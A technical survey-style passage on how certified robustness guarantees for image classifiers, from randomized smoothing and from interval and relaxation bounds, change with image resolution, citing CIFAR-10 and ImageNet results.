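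The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to probability distributions. If both properties hold, the map roughly preserves distances. How well it can do so is limited by the norm's cotype-2 constant, a classical quantity from geometry. This constant compares the length of a sum of vectors with random signs to the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. For the d vectors that each change one pixel value by 1, the signed sum always has ℓ∞ length 1, while the square root is √d. The same factor of √d appears in the radius.

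Under the ℓ∞ norm, the accuracy condition in the theorem is stricter than Yang and colleagues suggest by calling it very mild. Two images are at ℓ∞ distance 1 if they differ only in one value, which is 0 in one image and 1 in the other. The condition requires such a pair to remain distinguishable after noise is added, which no image classifier needs. Noise that grew with √d would blur these pairs together but might still preserve differences spread over many pixels. The theorem therefore excludes very wide noise through its accuracy condition, without showing that such noise ruins classification. Its constants are also unspecified, so it gives no radius in grey levels for a particular image size.

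The same paper shows that cube-shaped noise is best against ℓ1 attacks. Although the ℓ∞ attacker's options form a cube, the ideal noise shape against ℓ∞ attacks is a complicated polytope that a sphere approximates to within a constant factor. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, spherically symmetric noise certified more ℓ∞ robustness than cubical noise did.

### What happened on CIFAR-10

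The limits depend on p1 and p2, so a new noise shape could still help if networks classified images better under it. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training a separate ResNet-110, a standard deep network, for each noise shape and each σ, and certifying 500 test images. They found that p1 depended on the variance of the noise and hardly at all on its shape. Their upper limits for generalized Gaussian noise stayed within a constant factor of the actual Gaussian certificates, as the theory predicts.

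They then compared CIFAR-10 images at 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32, with σ fixed at 0.12. As resolution increased, p1 rose enough to outweigh the factor of d^(1/2−1/p), so certified radii for p above 2 grew. At σ = 0.25, however, the median ℓ2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet, a harder task, than on CIFAR-10, and the radii for higher p fell almost as fast as the formula predicts at constant p1. For ℓ∞, the predicted fall is a factor of 7.

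Blum and colleagues first tried to certify as many images as possible at a small budget. They combined Gaussian noise of σ = 0.12 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on an image and on a perturbed copy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this certified 62.6% of test images, with 78.8% ordinary accuracy. The best earlier smoothing result in their comparison was 60.8%, and the other methods certified between 45.9% and 54.0%. Smoothing was the leading ℓ∞ method at this image size and budget in 2020, despite the theorems. It can certify this budget at 32 × 32 because the required ℓ2 radius is only 0.43, a seventh of the radius required at 224 × 224.

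Their second experiment enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64. They kept σ/√d constant by raising the noise σ in proportion to the side length, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and scaled the ℓ2 radius used in training from 0.435 to 0.6525 and 0.87. The three curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius behaved similarly. Using 100,000 noisy copies caps the ℓ2 radius that can be certified, which limits the ℓ∞ radius to about 2.1 grey levels at all three sizes.

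Blum and colleagues read the matching curves as support for a certified radius proportional to σ/√d. The curves also show that the networks tolerated twice the noise on images twice as wide, since certified accuracy would otherwise have dropped. Enlarging the images added pixels but no new detail. The certified ℓ∞ radius did not shrink in either paper when the same scenes had more pixels, but it did shrink when the dataset changed and σ stayed the same.

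### What the theorems leave open

All three results concern certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the same class probabilities. Kumar and colleagues state this restriction and note that more information could in theory give larger certificates. A particular smoothed classifier can be far more robust than these certificates guarantee.

Two base classifiers for 224 × 224 images both have pA = 0.99 at σ = 0.5. One compares the average brightness with a threshold, and the other compares a single pixel value with a threshold. After smoothing, the first changes its answer when every value moves by 0.76 grey levels. The second changes only when its one value moves by 297 grey levels, which is more than the full range. The certificate depends on the classifier only through pA, so it is 0.76 grey levels for both.

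Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, argue on these grounds that the problem is the certificates, not smoothing. They study uniform noise over an ℓ2 ball and cone-shaped decision boundaries. The sharper the cone, the more the standard certificate underestimates the smoothed classifier's ℓ2 robustness. For the sharpest cones, the underestimate approaches its maximum as d grows, so the certificate can be worthless even on a trivial task.

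They also looked for signs of this on CIFAR-10, using three networks that Yang and colleagues had trained with uniform noise. If the standard certificate were the best possible at an image, the probability of the correct class would have to fall as the noise ball grows. When they enlarged the ball slightly, that probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. Better certificates therefore exist for those images, though the test does not measure how much better they are.

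### Certificates that use more information

A certificate can also use the slope of the smoothed class probability at x. Among all classifiers with the same pA, one with a flat boundary has the steepest slope. If the measured slope is gentler, the true boundary is not flat, and the certificate no longer has to allow for that case. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses this first-order information to obtain a certified region that extends farther in some directions than in others. But estimating a slope over d inputs takes many noisy samples, and *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the practical improvement as relatively marginal. Yang and colleagues report that an earlier method, which computes many statistics of the base classifier, is about 100 times slower than standard certification.

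Li and colleagues instead measure the correct class's probability under a second noise distribution. They smooth with a modified Gaussian whose samples vary widely in length, whereas ordinary Gaussian samples in high dimensions nearly all have a length close to σ√d. The second distribution is the same noise restricted to samples below a chosen length. If the classifier is almost always right on these shorter samples, many of the worst-case decision boundaries that the standard certificate allows for are impossible.

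Under one assumption, they prove an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d for sufficiently large d. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which does not shrink with image size. At σ = 0.5, this radius is about 2.6 grey levels, compared with 0.76 for the standard certificate at 224 × 224 and pA = 0.99. At 32 × 32, it would be smaller than the standard certificate's radius.

The theorem assumes that the base classifier makes no errors on a fixed share of the Gaussian noise samples, the shortest ones. Li and colleagues report evidence that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may satisfy this assumption for a significant portion of inputs. Taken literally, the assumption is very strong, because it requires the classifier to be right almost everywhere in a ball of radius close to σ√d, some 50 times the radius that the theorem certifies. At σ = 0.5, such a ball around any photograph extends about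 as far as a uniform grey image. Sampling can show that errors in the ball are rare, but not that there are none.

The certificates do not rely on this assumption, because the method computes each radius from the two measured probabilities. The growth with d is proved only for favourable classifiers, but in experiments with real networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified consistently larger radii than standard smoothing with the usual 100,000 samples.

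Ettedgui and colleagues prove that enough noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the smoothed classifier's true robustness. They use the extra distributions only to examine the base classifier, so predictions and ordinary accuracy stay the same. Their general construction divides the input space into a grid of small cubes and measures the classifier on each, so the number of distributions grows exponentially with d. Two distributions are enough if the decision boundary is known to be a cone, but nobody knows the shape of a trained network's boundary. Computing the worst case from several measurements is also a hard optimisation problem, and they leave a practical implementation to future work.

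In their survey, Kumari and colleagues found many theoretical studies of the dimension problem but few practical remedies, most of which add computation to an already slow method. Blum and colleagues suggested reducing the dimension before smoothing. Xia and colleagues follow this idea for ℓ2 by smoothing two smaller sub-images with m and n values, where m + n = d. Their upper limit on the radius is proportional to 1/√m + 1/√n. When the halves are equal, this sum is about 2.8/√d, which is larger than 1/√d but shrinks at the same rate as d grows.

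## Noise tolerance and the ℓ2 certificate as images grow

The factor of 1/√d in the ℓ∞ radius assumes that the noise level σ and the class probabilities stay the same as images grow. Cohen and colleagues argue that σ can grow too. They show a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 × 56 and 224 × 224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognise in the large version but not in the small one, because averaging neighbouring pixels in the large version cancels much of the noise but preserves the bird.

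### Doubling the resolution doubles the radius

Cohen and colleagues made this argument precise in a proposition about average pooling. Let x be a large image, and let x′ be the small image obtained by averaging each 2 × 2 block of x. Given any smoothed classifier for small images, with base classifier f′ and noise level σ′, one can build a smoothed classifier for large images that predicts the same class at x as the original does at x′, with twice the certified ℓ2 radius.

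The new base classifier averages each 2 × 2 block and passes the result to f′. The new noise level is σ = 2σ′, so the four independent noise values in each block each have variance 4σ′², and averaging them divides the variance by four, to σ′². Because the blocks do not overlap, the averaged noise is also independent from one small pixel to the next. So f′ receives x′ plus Gaussian noise of level σ′, as in the original classifier, and the class probabilities don't change. The certified radius is proportional to σ when these probabilities are fixed, so it doubles.

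With k × k blocks, the same argument gives k times the noise and k times the radius. The input dimension d grows by a factor of k², so the noise and the radius both grow in proportion to √d.

The proposition doesn't require the pixels within a block to be equal, so it applies to real photographs. If they are equal, as in an image enlarged by copying pixels, k is also the largest possible gain in noise tolerance, because the average of the noisy values contains all the information they carry about their common value. If the pixels differ, the fine detail could help a classifier tolerate still more noise, but heavy noise hides faint detail first.

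The proof also requires the noisy pixel values to be unbounded. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 raises σ from 0.5 to 3.5, which is 3.5 times the full pixel range. If the noisy values were clipped to the range from 0 to 1, the block averages would no longer have the distribution the proof requires.

### Fixed noise and growing noise

Whether the ℓ∞ radius shrinks depends on what stays fixed as the image grows. For two classes and pA = 0.99, the standard certificate gives these radii:

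| Image | σ | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 0.5 | 1.16 | 5.4 |
| 224 × 224, same noise | 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| 224 × 224, noise scaled with √d | 3.5 | 8.14 | 5.4 |

The limits for p above 2 are consistent with the last row because they restrict the radius only relative to σ, and σ itself can still grow.

The middle row understates pA if the two images show the same scene. At σ = 0.5 on the large image, averaging 7 × 7 blocks reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 0.07, so f′ makes far fewer mistakes and pA rises well above 0.99. Kumar and colleagues saw this effect when they held σ fixed and raised the resolution of CIFAR-10 images.

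If the decision boundary is flat, the rise in pA fully offsets the smaller σ. Cohen and colleagues prove that the certificate for a linear classifier equals the exact distance to the boundary at every noise level, so the exact ℓ2 radius on the large image in the example is 8.14 at both σ = 0.5 and σ = 3.5. But certifying that radius at σ = 0.5 requires showing that the base classifier errs on fewer than one in 10⁵⁹ noisy copies, which would take about 10⁶⁰ samples. With the usual 100,000 copies, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 cannot exceed about 1.9, or 1.25 grey levels in ℓ∞. For a flat boundary, the noise therefore has to grow with resolution only because sampling can't measure probabilities that close to 1.

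A network also has to classify images with the larger noise. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy falls when the noise level in training differs from the level in smoothing, and that training with too little noise seems worse than training with too much. The pooled classifier needs no retraining because the inputs to f′ still have noise of level σ′, but it can use only what is visible in the small image.

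### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at the same noise level

The proposition compares one scene at two sizes, whereas published results usually compare datasets. Cohen and colleagues report the following certified accuracies at σ = 0.50, where radius 0 means ordinary accuracy:

| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10 (32 × 32) | ImageNet (224 × 224) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 46% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 29% |

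Certified accuracy on ImageNet starts below that on CIFAR-10 but is well above it at larger radii. At radius 1.0, the certificate covers about 65% of the correctly classified ImageNet images but only 33% of those from CIFAR-10. The greater noise tolerance of larger images seems to explain this gap, which appears even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes.

The table can't prove this because the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 experiments differ in more than image size. The ImageNet classifier was a ResNet-50 and the CIFAR-10 classifier a 110-layer residual network, and ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images. The ImageNet figures come from 500 test images and the CIFAR-10 figures from the full test set. The small ImageNet sample matters least, since its standard error is about two percentage points and the gap at radius 1.0 is fifteen.

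Better training closed most of that gap. Li and colleagues tested newer training methods in 2022, using 1,000 images per dataset and the best of three noise levels at each radius. With the standard certificate, the best results at radius 1.0 were 34.2% on CIFAR-10 and 36.8% on ImageNet. At radius 2.0 they were 13.9% and 19.1%. The comparison with the 2019 table is not exact because they used a modified form of Gaussian noise. Still, ImageNet's lead at radius 1.0 fell from fifteen points to under three, so the original lead can't have come mainly from image size.

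Certified ℓ∞ robustness is much weaker on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. ImageNet would need an ℓ2 radius of 7.0 to match the ℓ∞ guarantee that a radius of 1.0 gives on CIFAR-10, but Cohen and colleagues certified only 12% of ImageNet images at a radius of 3.0. Li and colleagues observe that the probability of the correct class is almost constant across datasets, so the ℓ2 radius stays roughly constant while the ℓ∞ radius shrinks as images grow.

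This is consistent with the proposition. An ImageNet photograph reduced to 32 × 32 is much harder to classify than a CIFAR-10 image, and this added difficulty probably offsets much of the noise tolerance that extra pixels provide.

### Whether the ℓ2 radius is cursed too

Some papers make a stronger claim, that the ℓ2 radius itself falls as 1/√d. It comes from a bound that Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues proved in *Completing the Picture* (2021). The bound covers every continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin, a much larger family than independent noise. If the top class has smoothed probability p, any ℓ2 radius certified from p alone satisfies

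r < (5/√d) · Ψ⁻¹(p / (1 − 5×10⁻⁷)).

Here Ψ(R) is the probability that the noise vector is shorter than R, so Ψ⁻¹ turns a probability into a length.

The proof constructs a base classifier that fails just beyond this radius. It starts with a ball of radius R around x that contains slightly more than a share p of the noise. A plane at distance 5R/√d from x cuts the ball, and the classifier returns the top class only on the part that contains x. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball lies close to any plane through its centre. With a suitable choice of direction, the cut therefore removes only about five ten-millionths of the noise, and the top class keeps its share p. Moving the image by 5R/√d can then place it on the plane. The noise is symmetric about the moved image, so at most half of it falls on the side where the classifier returns the top class, and the top class loses its majority.

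Xia and colleagues read the bound as a radius that "diminishes with the expansion of d", and the poster by Wu and colleagues summarises it the same way. But Ψ⁻¹ also depends on d. Gaussian noise with a fixed σ has length close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ, so the two factors of √d cancel. For p = 0.99:

| Image size | Ψ⁻¹ | Upper bound on r | Gaussian certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
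| 32 × 32 | 57.1σ | 5.15σ | 2.33σ |
| 224 × 224 | 389.6σ | 5.02σ | 2.33σ |

The bound is about 5σ at both sizes. Sampling imposes a tighter limit, because the radius certified from 100,000 noisy copies cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

The bound falls as 1/√d only if the length of the noise vector stays fixed as the image grows, which requires the noise on each value to shrink in proportion to 1/√d. Wu and colleagues plot one comparison in which σ shrinks as d grows. There is little reason to smooth this way, because larger images tolerate more noise.

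The abstract of *Completing the Picture* more accurately describes upper bounds with a "constant multiplier" of order 1/√d, and adds that training with noise can alleviate some of the limits in practice. The theorem does establish that a new noise shape cannot improve the ℓ2 certificate much. Unless the length of the noise varies widely, the radius stays below roughly five times the root-mean-square noise per value, about twice what Gaussian noise achieves at p = 0.99.

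### Noise levels that vary with the image

Dimension does restrict ℓ2 smoothing when σ varies between images. Varying σ is attractive because some images lie far from any decision boundary and could tolerate heavy noise, while others need light noise to be classified at all. With a single σ, certified accuracy drops suddenly to zero at the largest radius the samples can support. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník et al., 2021) calls these drops "certified accuracy waterfalls" and lists them among the reasons for trying input-dependent noise.

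They also show that earlier input-dependent methods lacked formal guarantees, so their certificates were not justified. An attacker who moves the image from x to x + δ also changes the noise level σ that the classifier uses. In high dimensions, a small change in σ is easy to detect because nearly all Gaussian noise vectors with a given σ have about the same length.

Suppose σ is 1% larger at x + δ than at x. At 32 × 32, the typical noise lengths at the two points differ by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the two distributions overlap heavily. At 224 × 224, they differ by about 5.5 standard deviations, and you could tell which point a noise vector belongs to from its length alone more than 99% of the time. A base classifier could then be right on nearly every noisy copy at x and wrong on nearly every copy at x + δ, even if δ is tiny. Real networks are unlikely to behave this way, but we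 can't rule it out from the class probabilities at x.

A valid certificate therefore requires σ to be nearly constant around each image. Súkeník and colleagues express this as a low semi-elasticity, which is the relative change of σ per unit of distance. The largest relative change that keeps the two sets of noise lengths overlapping is proportional to 1/√d, so it is seven times smaller at 224 × 224 than at 32 × 32. Choosing σ once for each resolution avoids the problem, since an attacker who alters pixel values can't change the image's size.

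### Classes with bounded regions

Heavy noise can also remove a class from the smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a one-dimensional input and σ = 1. The base classifier returns one class on a short interval around zero and another class everywhere else. If the interval runs from −0.6 to 0.6, noise centred at zero lands inside it only 45% of the time. Noise centred anywhere else lands there less often, so the smoothed classifier never returns the inner class.

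With more input values, a bounded region has to be much wider to survive. Suppose the inner class occupies a ball of radius ρ. A noisy copy of an image at distance s from the centre lies about √(s² + σ²d) from the centre, so the inner class wins the vote only where

s < √(ρ² − σ²d).

With σ = 0.25, a ball of radius 15 shrinks to a radius of about 5.7 at 32 × 32. At 64 × 64 the ball disappears, because the typical length of the noise, 27.7, exceeds its radius.

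If the larger image shows the same scene, distances between images also double, and the ball might have a radius of 30. Smoothing at σ = 0.25 would shrink it to a radius of about 11.5. But keeping the same ℓ∞ guarantee on the larger image requires σ = 0.5, which gives the noise a length of 55.4, and the ball disappears again.

The pooled classifier avoids this because its regions are not balls. Changes that average to zero within every block have no effect on its answer, so each region extends without limit in those directions. The noise that remains after pooling is exactly that of the small image, and the region shrinks by the same proportion as before. So noise can grow with resolution only if the base classifier depends little on fine detail in the noisy image. Training on noisy images encourages this but, unlike pooling, does not guarantee it. A network that classifies most noisy copies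 correctly must have regions that extend as far as the noise, at least in most directions.

### Double sampling

Double sampling randomized smoothing aims for a radius that grows with √d while σ stays fixed. Kumari and colleagues, surveying the field in 2023, credited it as the only work so far with proofs and a possible solution to the dimension problem. Its guarantee of at least 0.02σ√d in ℓ2 assumes that the base classifier makes no errors on the shortest noise samples, and depends on an unusual kind of noise. The density of a noise vector z is proportional to

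‖z‖₂^(−2k) · exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ′²)), with σ′ = σ√(d/(d − 2k)).

The first factor gives short vectors more weight, but the larger σ′ compensates, so the root-mean-square length is still σ√d. The theorem requires k to be within 15 of d/2, so d − 2k is at most 30 however large the image is. The length of the noise varies, relative to its average, as much as the length of a Gaussian vector with only d − 2k entries. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used k = d/2 − 4, which makes the noise length vary by about a quarter of its average, compared with 0.2% for ordinary Gaussian noise.

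This variation in noise length allows a larger certified radius. Suppose the base classifier is always right within a distance of σ√d from x. With ordinary Gaussian noise, about half of the noisy copies of x fall within that distance. Moving the image pushes more copies outside it, so the share known to be classified correctly falls below one half. With the modified noise and k = d/2 − 4, about 57% of the copies of x fall inside, because a few very long noise vectors raise the root-mean-square length, σ√d, above the median. The image can therefore move a distance proportional to σ√d before the share reaches one half. Li and colleagues prove that without noise of this kind, no certification method can reach a radius proportional to √d in this setting.

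Other departures from Gaussian noise may not help. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (Shu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) derives the certified radius for a family called Exponential Standard Gaussian noise. That radius converges to the standard formula as the input dimension d increases.

Li and colleagues compute a certificate by considering every base classifier that matches the probabilities measured under both noise distributions, and finding the lowest probability that any of them assigns to the correct class at x + δ. A duality argument reduces this search to finding two numbers, and the radius is certified if the lowest probability stays above one half. For two classes, they prove that a single extra distribution can recover the exact robust radius if it covers exactly the decision region of one class, but finding that distribution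 requires knowing the region in advance.

Sampling error removes most of the theoretical growth. A finite sample cannot prove that the classifier is right on every short noise vector, and in the worst case the undetected errors lie where they do the most damage after the image is perturbed. In simulations that allowed for this, Li and colleagues found that the √d growth was quickly suppressed, though the radius stayed larger than the standard one and rose with the number of samples.

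Their experiments gave both methods 100,000 noisy copies per image, which double sampling split equally between the two distributions. At an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, certified accuracy was:

| Dataset | Training | Standard certificate | Double sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Noisy images | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noisy images | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | Noisy images | 13.7% | 18.7% |
| MNIST | Consistency | 35.6% | 41.9% |
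| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| ImageNet | Consistency | 19.1% | 22.6% |

Consistency training penalises a network for giving different predictions on different noisy copies of an image. Its gains in percentage points are largest on MNIST, which has the fewest input values, so they don't increase with the input dimension d.

The radius at which 20% of test images remain certified gives a more direct comparison. For networks trained simply on noisy images, interpolating between the reported radii suggests that double sampling raised this radius from about 0.97 to 1.03 on CIFAR-10 and from about 1.6 to 1.9 on ImageNet. The gain is larger on ImageNet, where Li and colleagues found that their assumption about short noise samples held better. But the ImageNet radius is less than twice the CIFAR-10 radius, and it would be seven times as large if it grew in proportion to √d.

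Training may account for part of the shortfall. When Li and colleagues smoothed ImageNet networks trained with ordinary Gaussian noise using the modified noise, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius. Training with the modified noise improved certified robustness overall but helped the standard certificate more, which reduced double sampling's advantage. Li and colleagues suggest that training designed for double sampling could increase that advantage again. In their 2022 comparison, ordinary Gaussian smoothing with strong training and the standard certificate still gave certified accuracy similar to or slightly higher than that of double sampling.

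## Interval and relaxation bounds as the number of inputs grows

Interval and relaxation methods avoid the conversion between norms that weakens smoothing on large images. An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets each input value vary within an interval from ε below to ε above it. These methods start from exactly those intervals, so no factor of √d enters at the input. If the input dimension weakens the certificate, it does so inside the network, where the computed bounds can become much wider than the true range of values.

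### The interval rule

Suppose the inputs to a layer lie in intervals whose centres and half-widths are the vectors x and ε. A linear layer with weights W and bias b gives intervals with centres Wx + b and half-widths |W|ε, where |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so an input between l and u gives an output between max(0, l) and max(0, u). For example, the interval from −3 to 5 becomes the interval from 0 to 5.

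After one linear layer, each output's interval is exact. An attacker can reach either end by following the signs of the weights, as with the linear classifier. But different outputs usually need different perturbations to reach their upper ends. Together, the intervals form a box that contains combinations of outputs no input can produce, and the next layer's bounds allow for all of them.

### A layer followed by its inverse

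Take four pixel values of 100, 120, 90 and 110, and a budget of 2 grey levels. A linear layer computes four sums and differences:

| Value | Formula | Centre | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2 | 210 | 206 to 214 |
| h₂ | (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/2 | −20 | −24 to −16 |
| h₃ | (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2 | 10 | 6 to 14 |
| h₄ | (x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄)/2 | 0 | −4 to 4 |

Each half-width is 4 × ½ × 2 = 4. The next layer inverts this one, so its first output is (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄)/2, which equals x₁ and has a true range of 98 to 102. The interval rule instead gives a half-width of 4 × ½ × 4 = 8, or a range of 92 to 108.

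Reaching 108 would require all four intermediate values to be at their upper ends at once. But h₁ reaches 214 only when every pixel rises by 2, and then h₂, h₃ and h₄ stay at their centres because the pixel changes cancel in each of them. The interval rule does not account for this connection.

The same construction works with larger orthogonal matrices whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d. The absolute weights in each row add up to √d, so the interval half-width grows from ε to ε√d after one layer and to dε after its inverse, while the true half-width is still ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation of up to one grey level would give an interval half-width of 3,072 grey levels, twelve times the full pixel range.

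Relaxation methods such as CROWN avoid this problem by bounding each value with linear functions of the inputs, so the sums and differences cancel and the bound on x₁ is exact. They lose precision only at ReLUs whose input can be either positive or negative within the budget.

### What changes with image size in a convolutional network

Interval bounds loosen in proportion to d, as in this example, when a layer connects every output to every input. In a convolutional layer, each output adds up only the values under a small kernel. A 3 × 3 kernel has 27 weights on a colour image and 576 on 64 channels. If the weights have equal magnitude and an ℓ2 norm of 1, these layers multiply the half-width by at most 5.2 and 24 respectively, whether the image is 32 × 32 or 224 × 224.

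Resolution still matters because a network for larger images usually has a different architecture. If an image is seven times as wide, an output's receptive field (the region of the image that affects it) must also be seven times as wide to cover the same part of the scene. This takes about three more downsampling stages if each one halves the width. In every extra layer with mixed positive and negative weights, the interval rule may again treat dependent values as independent.

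An extra stage can leave the bounds just as tight. If it averages non-overlapping blocks of pixels, each pixel affects only one average, so the averages vary independently. Their intervals still have half-width ε, and together they contain exactly the combinations of values the averages can take. Adding 7 × 7 average pooling in front of a 32 × 32 network therefore gives the same interval bounds on a 224 × 224 image as the network alone gives on the averaged image, even though d is 49 times larger.

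Dense final layers are more sensitive to image size. Suppose a network halves the height and width twice and then connects all its features to each class score. With 64 channels, it has 4,096 features for a 32 × 32 image and 200,704 for a 224 × 224 image. The half-width of each score's interval grows 49-fold if the weights keep the same size, or 7-fold if they shrink enough to keep their ℓ2 norm constant. Much of this growth is real, because an attacker can change distant parts of the image independently and push all of them in the harmful direction. Averaging each channel over all positions before the last layer prevents this growth.

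Larger images also produce more undecided ReLUs, whose input intervals contain both negative and positive values. A convolutional layer has a ReLU for every channel at every position, so it has 49 times as many at 224 × 224 as at 32 × 32. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that only about 1% of ReLUs are undecided in the networks and perturbation budgets usually studied. If that share stays the same, a network with 1,000 undecided ReLUs on the small image has 49,000 on the large one.

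In a relaxation method, each undecided ReLU adds some error. The tightest convex region for a single undecided ReLU with input between l and u is a triangle whose upper edge runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). The gap between this edge and the ReLU is largest at an input of zero, where it equals −lu/(u − l), or 0.5 when the input runs from −1 to 1. These errors can add up across the network, so 49 times as many undecided ReLUs can make the final bound much looser unless each one has less influence on the score.

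### Measuring the tightness of intervals

Mao and colleagues define tightness as the half-width of the true output range divided by the half-width that the interval rule gives. A tightness of 1 means the intervals are exact, and a value near 0 means they are far too wide. For two linear layers, the true half-widths are |W₂W₁|ε and the interval half-widths are |W₂||W₁|ε. The interval rule takes absolute values before multiplying, so contributions of opposite sign cannot cancel. The four-pixel example has a tightness of 1/4, and the general version has 1/d.

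The true range of a ReLU network usually takes too long to compute. Mao and colleagues therefore consider a box around the image so small that no ReLU changes state, which lets them treat the network as linear. On a small MNIST network, they compared this local estimate with exact results. The relative error was at most 0.5% for perturbation budgets up to 0.05, the value used in training, and 2.2% at 0.1.

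Two linear layers have a tightness of 1 only if, for each pair of input and output, the contributions through all the intermediate values have the same sign. If no weight is zero and no combined weight from an input to an output is zero, every output must divide the inputs into the same two groups, one that raises the score and one that lowers it. Two classes could then differ only in how strongly they respond to each pixel and in which group raises their score. In a d × d layer, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely, which is 7 of 16 for four inputs but fewer than one in a thousand for 3,072.

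Random weights are far from meeting this condition. Mao and colleagues prove that two layers of random Gaussian weights have an expected tightness of about √(π/(2n)), where n is the number of intermediate values, which gives 0.056 for n = 500. Expected tightness falls exponentially with depth. The formula does not include the number of inputs, which mattered in the orthogonal example only because a d × d layer also has d intermediate values.

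Another of their theorems compares the input dimension with the number of independent directions in which the data vary. One layer compresses d inputs into k values, and the next rebuilds the inputs. If the data vary in only k directions, the network can rebuild every image perfectly, but the box around it grows. For random directions and large d, the interval half-width is about 0.64k times ε, while the true half-width is about 0.8√k times ε. When k = 100, these are about 64ε and 8ε. Both widths depend on k and hardly at all on d, so in this model extra pixels loosen the bounds only if they add new directions of variation.

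### What IBP training does to tightness

Certified training favours weights that make the bounds tight, and Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for IBP training of linear networks. They show that the perturbation part of the loss never pushes the weights towards lower tightness if two conditions hold. Tightness must be the same for every input-output pair, and a change in the weights must affect the true sensitivity much less than it affects the interval bound. The second condition is met if the ratio of the first effect to the second is at most 1/(1 + 4M), where M is the largest ℓ1 norm among the outputs' combined weights.

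The theorem can depend on the input dimension d through M. If an output's combined weights have equal magnitude and an ℓ2 norm of 1, M equals √d. The allowed ratio is then about 0.0045 at 32 × 32 and 0.0006 at 224 × 224, so the theorem covers fewer networks as images grow. IBP training may still work outside these limits, since the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

Experiments with ReLU networks show the same effect much more broadly. Mao and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with one four-layer architecture:

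| Training method | Budget | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Attacks only | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
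| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

COLT uses no interval bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a mild penalty. SABR applies the interval rule to a small box around an adversarial example instead of to the whole permitted region. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

Ordinary accuracy falls as tightness rises at both budgets. At 2/255, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy even though its intervals are about 30 times too wide. This is possible because the final proofs use a more precise verifier instead of relying on the intervals alone. At 8/255, the two methods with tightness close to 1 have the highest certified accuracy. Networks trained only against attacks have intervals hundreds of times too wide at either budget, which is consistent with De Palma's verifier being able to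 certify few images for such a network.

Experiments on large images usually use small perturbation budgets, where high tightness is least worthwhile. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, IBP training's restrictions reduced both certified and ordinary accuracy at budgets up to 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels. From 0.01 upwards, the extra tightness increased certified accuracy. Results on 64 × 64 TinyImageNet images at a budget of 1/255 follow the same pattern. With the standard network width, IBP has 25.33% ordinary and 19.46% certified accuracy, while SABR has 28.63% and 21.21%. None of these experiments varies resolution alone.

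### What relaxations can represent exactly

A relaxation may be unable to bound a function exactly, even if the network has ideal weights. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which piecewise linear functions can be represented by at least one ReLU network for which the relaxation computes the exact output range on every input box.

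With a single input, more precise relaxations can handle more functions. For interval bounds, such a network exists for every function that only rises or only falls, but not for |x|. CROWN-style bounds and the triangle relaxation can also handle every convex function, including |x|. Multi-neuron relaxations, which bound several ReLUs together, can handle every piecewise linear function of one input.

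Even with two inputs, the triangle relaxation can fail to give the exact upper bound on their maximum. A network can compute max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2. The resulting upper bound on the output is (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. Since max(x, y) never decreases as either input increases, evaluating the network at x = y = 1 gives the true maximum, which is 1.

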